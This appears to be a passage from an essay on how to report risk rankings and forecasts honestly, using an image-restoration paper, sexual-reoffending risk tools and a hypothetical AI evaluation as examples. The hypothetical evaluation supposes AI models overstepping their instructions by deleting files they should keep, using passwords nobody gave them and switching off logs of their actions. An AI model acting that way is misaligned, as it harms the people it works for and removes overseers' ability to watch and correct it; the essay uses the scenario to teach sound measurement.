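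Most of the nine models were small, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems available now. They are still a good reason to print the probability next to any phrase a language model chooses to describe it.

### Two reporting standards

A report should give readers what they need to check its claim. A ranking can be wrong, or mean less than it seems to, for several reasons, and each line of the table addresses one.

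| A ranking should state | Reason |
|---|---|
| The population ranked | First of six is a different claim from first of 600 |
| The date of the scores | Scores change, and an old list may be in the wrong order |
| Ties, and the rule for breaking them | The rule may decide which items make the list |
| Missing inputs and how the analyst filled them | An item may rank high or low because of a blank |
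| The range of ranks for each item | A lead of one place may depend on the choice of weights |
| Discrimination, with the event and data used to test it | Without a test, the order is only an opinion |
| That the score is not a probability | Readers may assume that it is |

If nobody has tested the score against events, the report should say so in place of an AUC.

A forecast makes a stronger claim, so it needs everything in the first table that applies and six more things.

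| A forecast should also state | Reason |
|---|---|
| The event | People must be able to agree afterwards whether it happened |
| The horizon | 6% a month and 6% a year are very different risks |
| The reference group | The same score can go with different rates in different groups |
| The base rate in that group | Readers need something to compare the forecast with |
| Calibration evidence | A good AUC does not show that the percentages are right |
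| Uncertainty, including about the choice of group | A narrow interval may apply to the wrong population |

Some of these take only a few words. For example, "Among the 1,200 men released in 2025" gives both the population and the date. Missing inputs and ranges of rank usually need their own table, but the main text should mention any that could change the decision.

### A score its authors call an ordering

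*SafeRestore* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows how to word a ranking clearly. Factories sometimes sharpen or enlarge an inspection photograph before software checks it for defects. This can hide a real defect or make the software detect one that isn't there. The paper's system compares the original image with five restored versions, then either returns the best one automatically or sends the case to a person for review.

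To choose between versions, the system gives each one two scores, one for each kind of error. Both scores come from logistic regression and lie between 0 and 1, so they look like probabilities. But the researchers trained the models as if errors and non-errors were equally common. If the true error rate is 10%, this multiplies the odds by nine, and an image with a 10% chance of an error gets a score of 0.5. Yang and Wang therefore write that the scores are "neither claimed nor required to be calibrated probabilities". They repeat this in the caption of the system diagram, where a hurried reader is likely to see it, and they also state their rule for ties.

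The error rates come from images that were not used to build the system or set its cutoff. The upper confidence limit for each kind of error had to be no higher than 15%. The main version met this limit for both kinds of error in only one of five training runs. On types of defect that had been held back, it lost evidence of the defect in 81% to 90% of cases. A reader can therefore see what the scores are for, how often the whole system fails and where the results stop applying.

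The method uses the scores as slightly more than a ranking. It rates each image by the larger of its two scores, which makes sense only if 0.4 on one scale is about as bad as 0.4 on the other. The error count doesn't depend on that assumption, because it measures how many of the resulting decisions were wrong.

### One AI evaluation reported three ways

Suppose an institute tests six AI models on 1 September 2026 for overstepping their instructions. The first test checks whether a model deletes files it should keep, the second whether it uses passwords nobody gave it, and the third whether it switches off the logs of its actions. Reviewers mark the model from 0 to 100 on each test for how often and how badly it misbehaves, and its risk score is the average of its marks. The maker of one model, Crane, did not allow the third test.

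| Model | Files | Passwords | Logs | Risk score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 80 | 70 | 66 | 72 | 1 |
| Egret | 75 | 60 | 57 | 64 | 2 or 3 |
| Finch | 60 | 70 | 62 | 64 | 2 or 3 |
| Crane | 50 | 55 | – | 35 to 68 | 2 to 6 |
| Plover | 45 | 40 | 41 | 42 | 4 or 5 |
| Wren | 40 | 36 | 32 | 36 | 5 or 6 |

Egret and Finch tie for second place, or for third if Crane is above them. A careless press release might report the result like this:

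> Heron is a high-risk model. Its risk score of 72% makes it twice as dangerous as Wren.

The percent sign makes an average of reviewers' marks look like a probability. Saying "twice as dangerous" treats the marks as amounts of danger. "High-risk" is undefined, so it could mean anything from "worst of these six" to "unsafe to use".

The ranking standard also calls for a test of discrimination. Suppose the institute had scored 12 older models with similar numbers of users before their release, and five of them had a confirmed incident within six months. If the AUC was 0.80, its standard error would be about 0.14. The institute could then write:

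> Heron had the highest risk score of the six models we tested on 1 September 2026. Egret and Finch tied behind it. Crane did not take the third test and could rank anywhere from second to sixth, or even first if that test counted for half the score. Among 12 older models, those with a later incident usually had higher scores than those without, but 12 models are too few for a precise test. The scores only rank the models. They are not probabilities, and a score of 72 does not mean twice the risk of a score of 36.

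No other fully tested model had a higher mark than Heron on any test, so changing the weights would not move any of them above it. Chance variation in the marks still could, so the institute should also repeat the tests and publish how much the ranks change.

This statement could help a company that has already decided to install one of the six. It doesn't help a company decide whether it needs to back up its files every hour. That takes a forecast:

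> Among companies that install Heron with its standard safeguards and give it 1,000 to 10,000 tasks a month, we expect about 6% to have at least one confirmed deletion of a protected file in the first 30 days. The rate could plausibly be from 3% to 10%. For five earlier models, we had forecast 3%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 7%, and the observed rates were 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 9%, an average of 4.6%.

None of this follows from the score of 72. The institute would need to follow companies that installed the earlier models, including those where nothing went wrong, record how much each company used them, and have each deletion confirmed. If it followed 500 companies for each model, a rate of 6% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points.

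The institute could narrow that margin by following more companies, but it would not learn from this how well the forecast applies to a new model. It can check that on only five earlier models, so its range for Heron is wider than two points either way and rests partly on judgement. It would also have to review the forecast whenever Heron's maker changed the model or its safeguards.

A company can act on the forecast even though it is rough. If the extra backups cost £500 a month and would prevent a £20,000 loss, they are worth buying when the chance of a deletion is above 2.5%. The whole range from 3% to 10% is above that.

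### Readers who skip the caveats

A practical objection to all this is that nobody reads the caveats. Busy officials will see "72", take it for a probability and move on, so an evaluator who has only a ranking might do better to publish no number. The jury experiment gives this objection some support, since its participants read a tutorial and then largely ignored the figures. *Evaluating layperson interpretation of actuarial sexual violence risk data* (Coaker, Batastini and colleagues, 2024) found something similar with 206 American adults. They overestimated the risk compared with an expert's probabilities, whichever of three ways the expert presented the results, but they tended to agree with the expert's category.

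Agreeing on a risk category helps little if people mean different things by it. Public Safety Canada's review found that evaluators use "low risk" and "high risk" in different senses and that decision-makers draw different conclusions from the same report. The label for a score of 1 has also changed, from "low" in an older *Static-99R Coding Form* to "average risk" in the 2021 workbook. Over roughly the same period, the five-year reoffending rate for that score in the routine norms fell from 3.8% to 3.2%, though a court that saw only the labels would think these men had become more dangerous.

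When the numbers are withheld, people therefore supply their own probability, and in the jury experiment most people's guesses were far too high. Coaker and colleagues did find that people who saw only the statistical results rated the man as more dangerous than other participants did, which is a reason to explain the numbers but not to hide them.

The objection to publishing a score is stronger when the score supports only a ranking. Readers who see "72 out of 100" may treat it as a percentage even if the report warns them not to. The institute could put "highest of six" in its headline without depriving readers of anything they could properly use, and move the scores to an appendix for people who want to check the calculation.

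When there is good evidence for a forecast, the main sentence should give the number and the base rate, with a graph if there is room. Any label should come with its definition, such as "high, meaning above 5% in 30 days". Before publishing, the institute could show a draft to a few intended readers and ask them how likely the event is. If they read "6%" and answer "more likely than not", the report needs rewriting.
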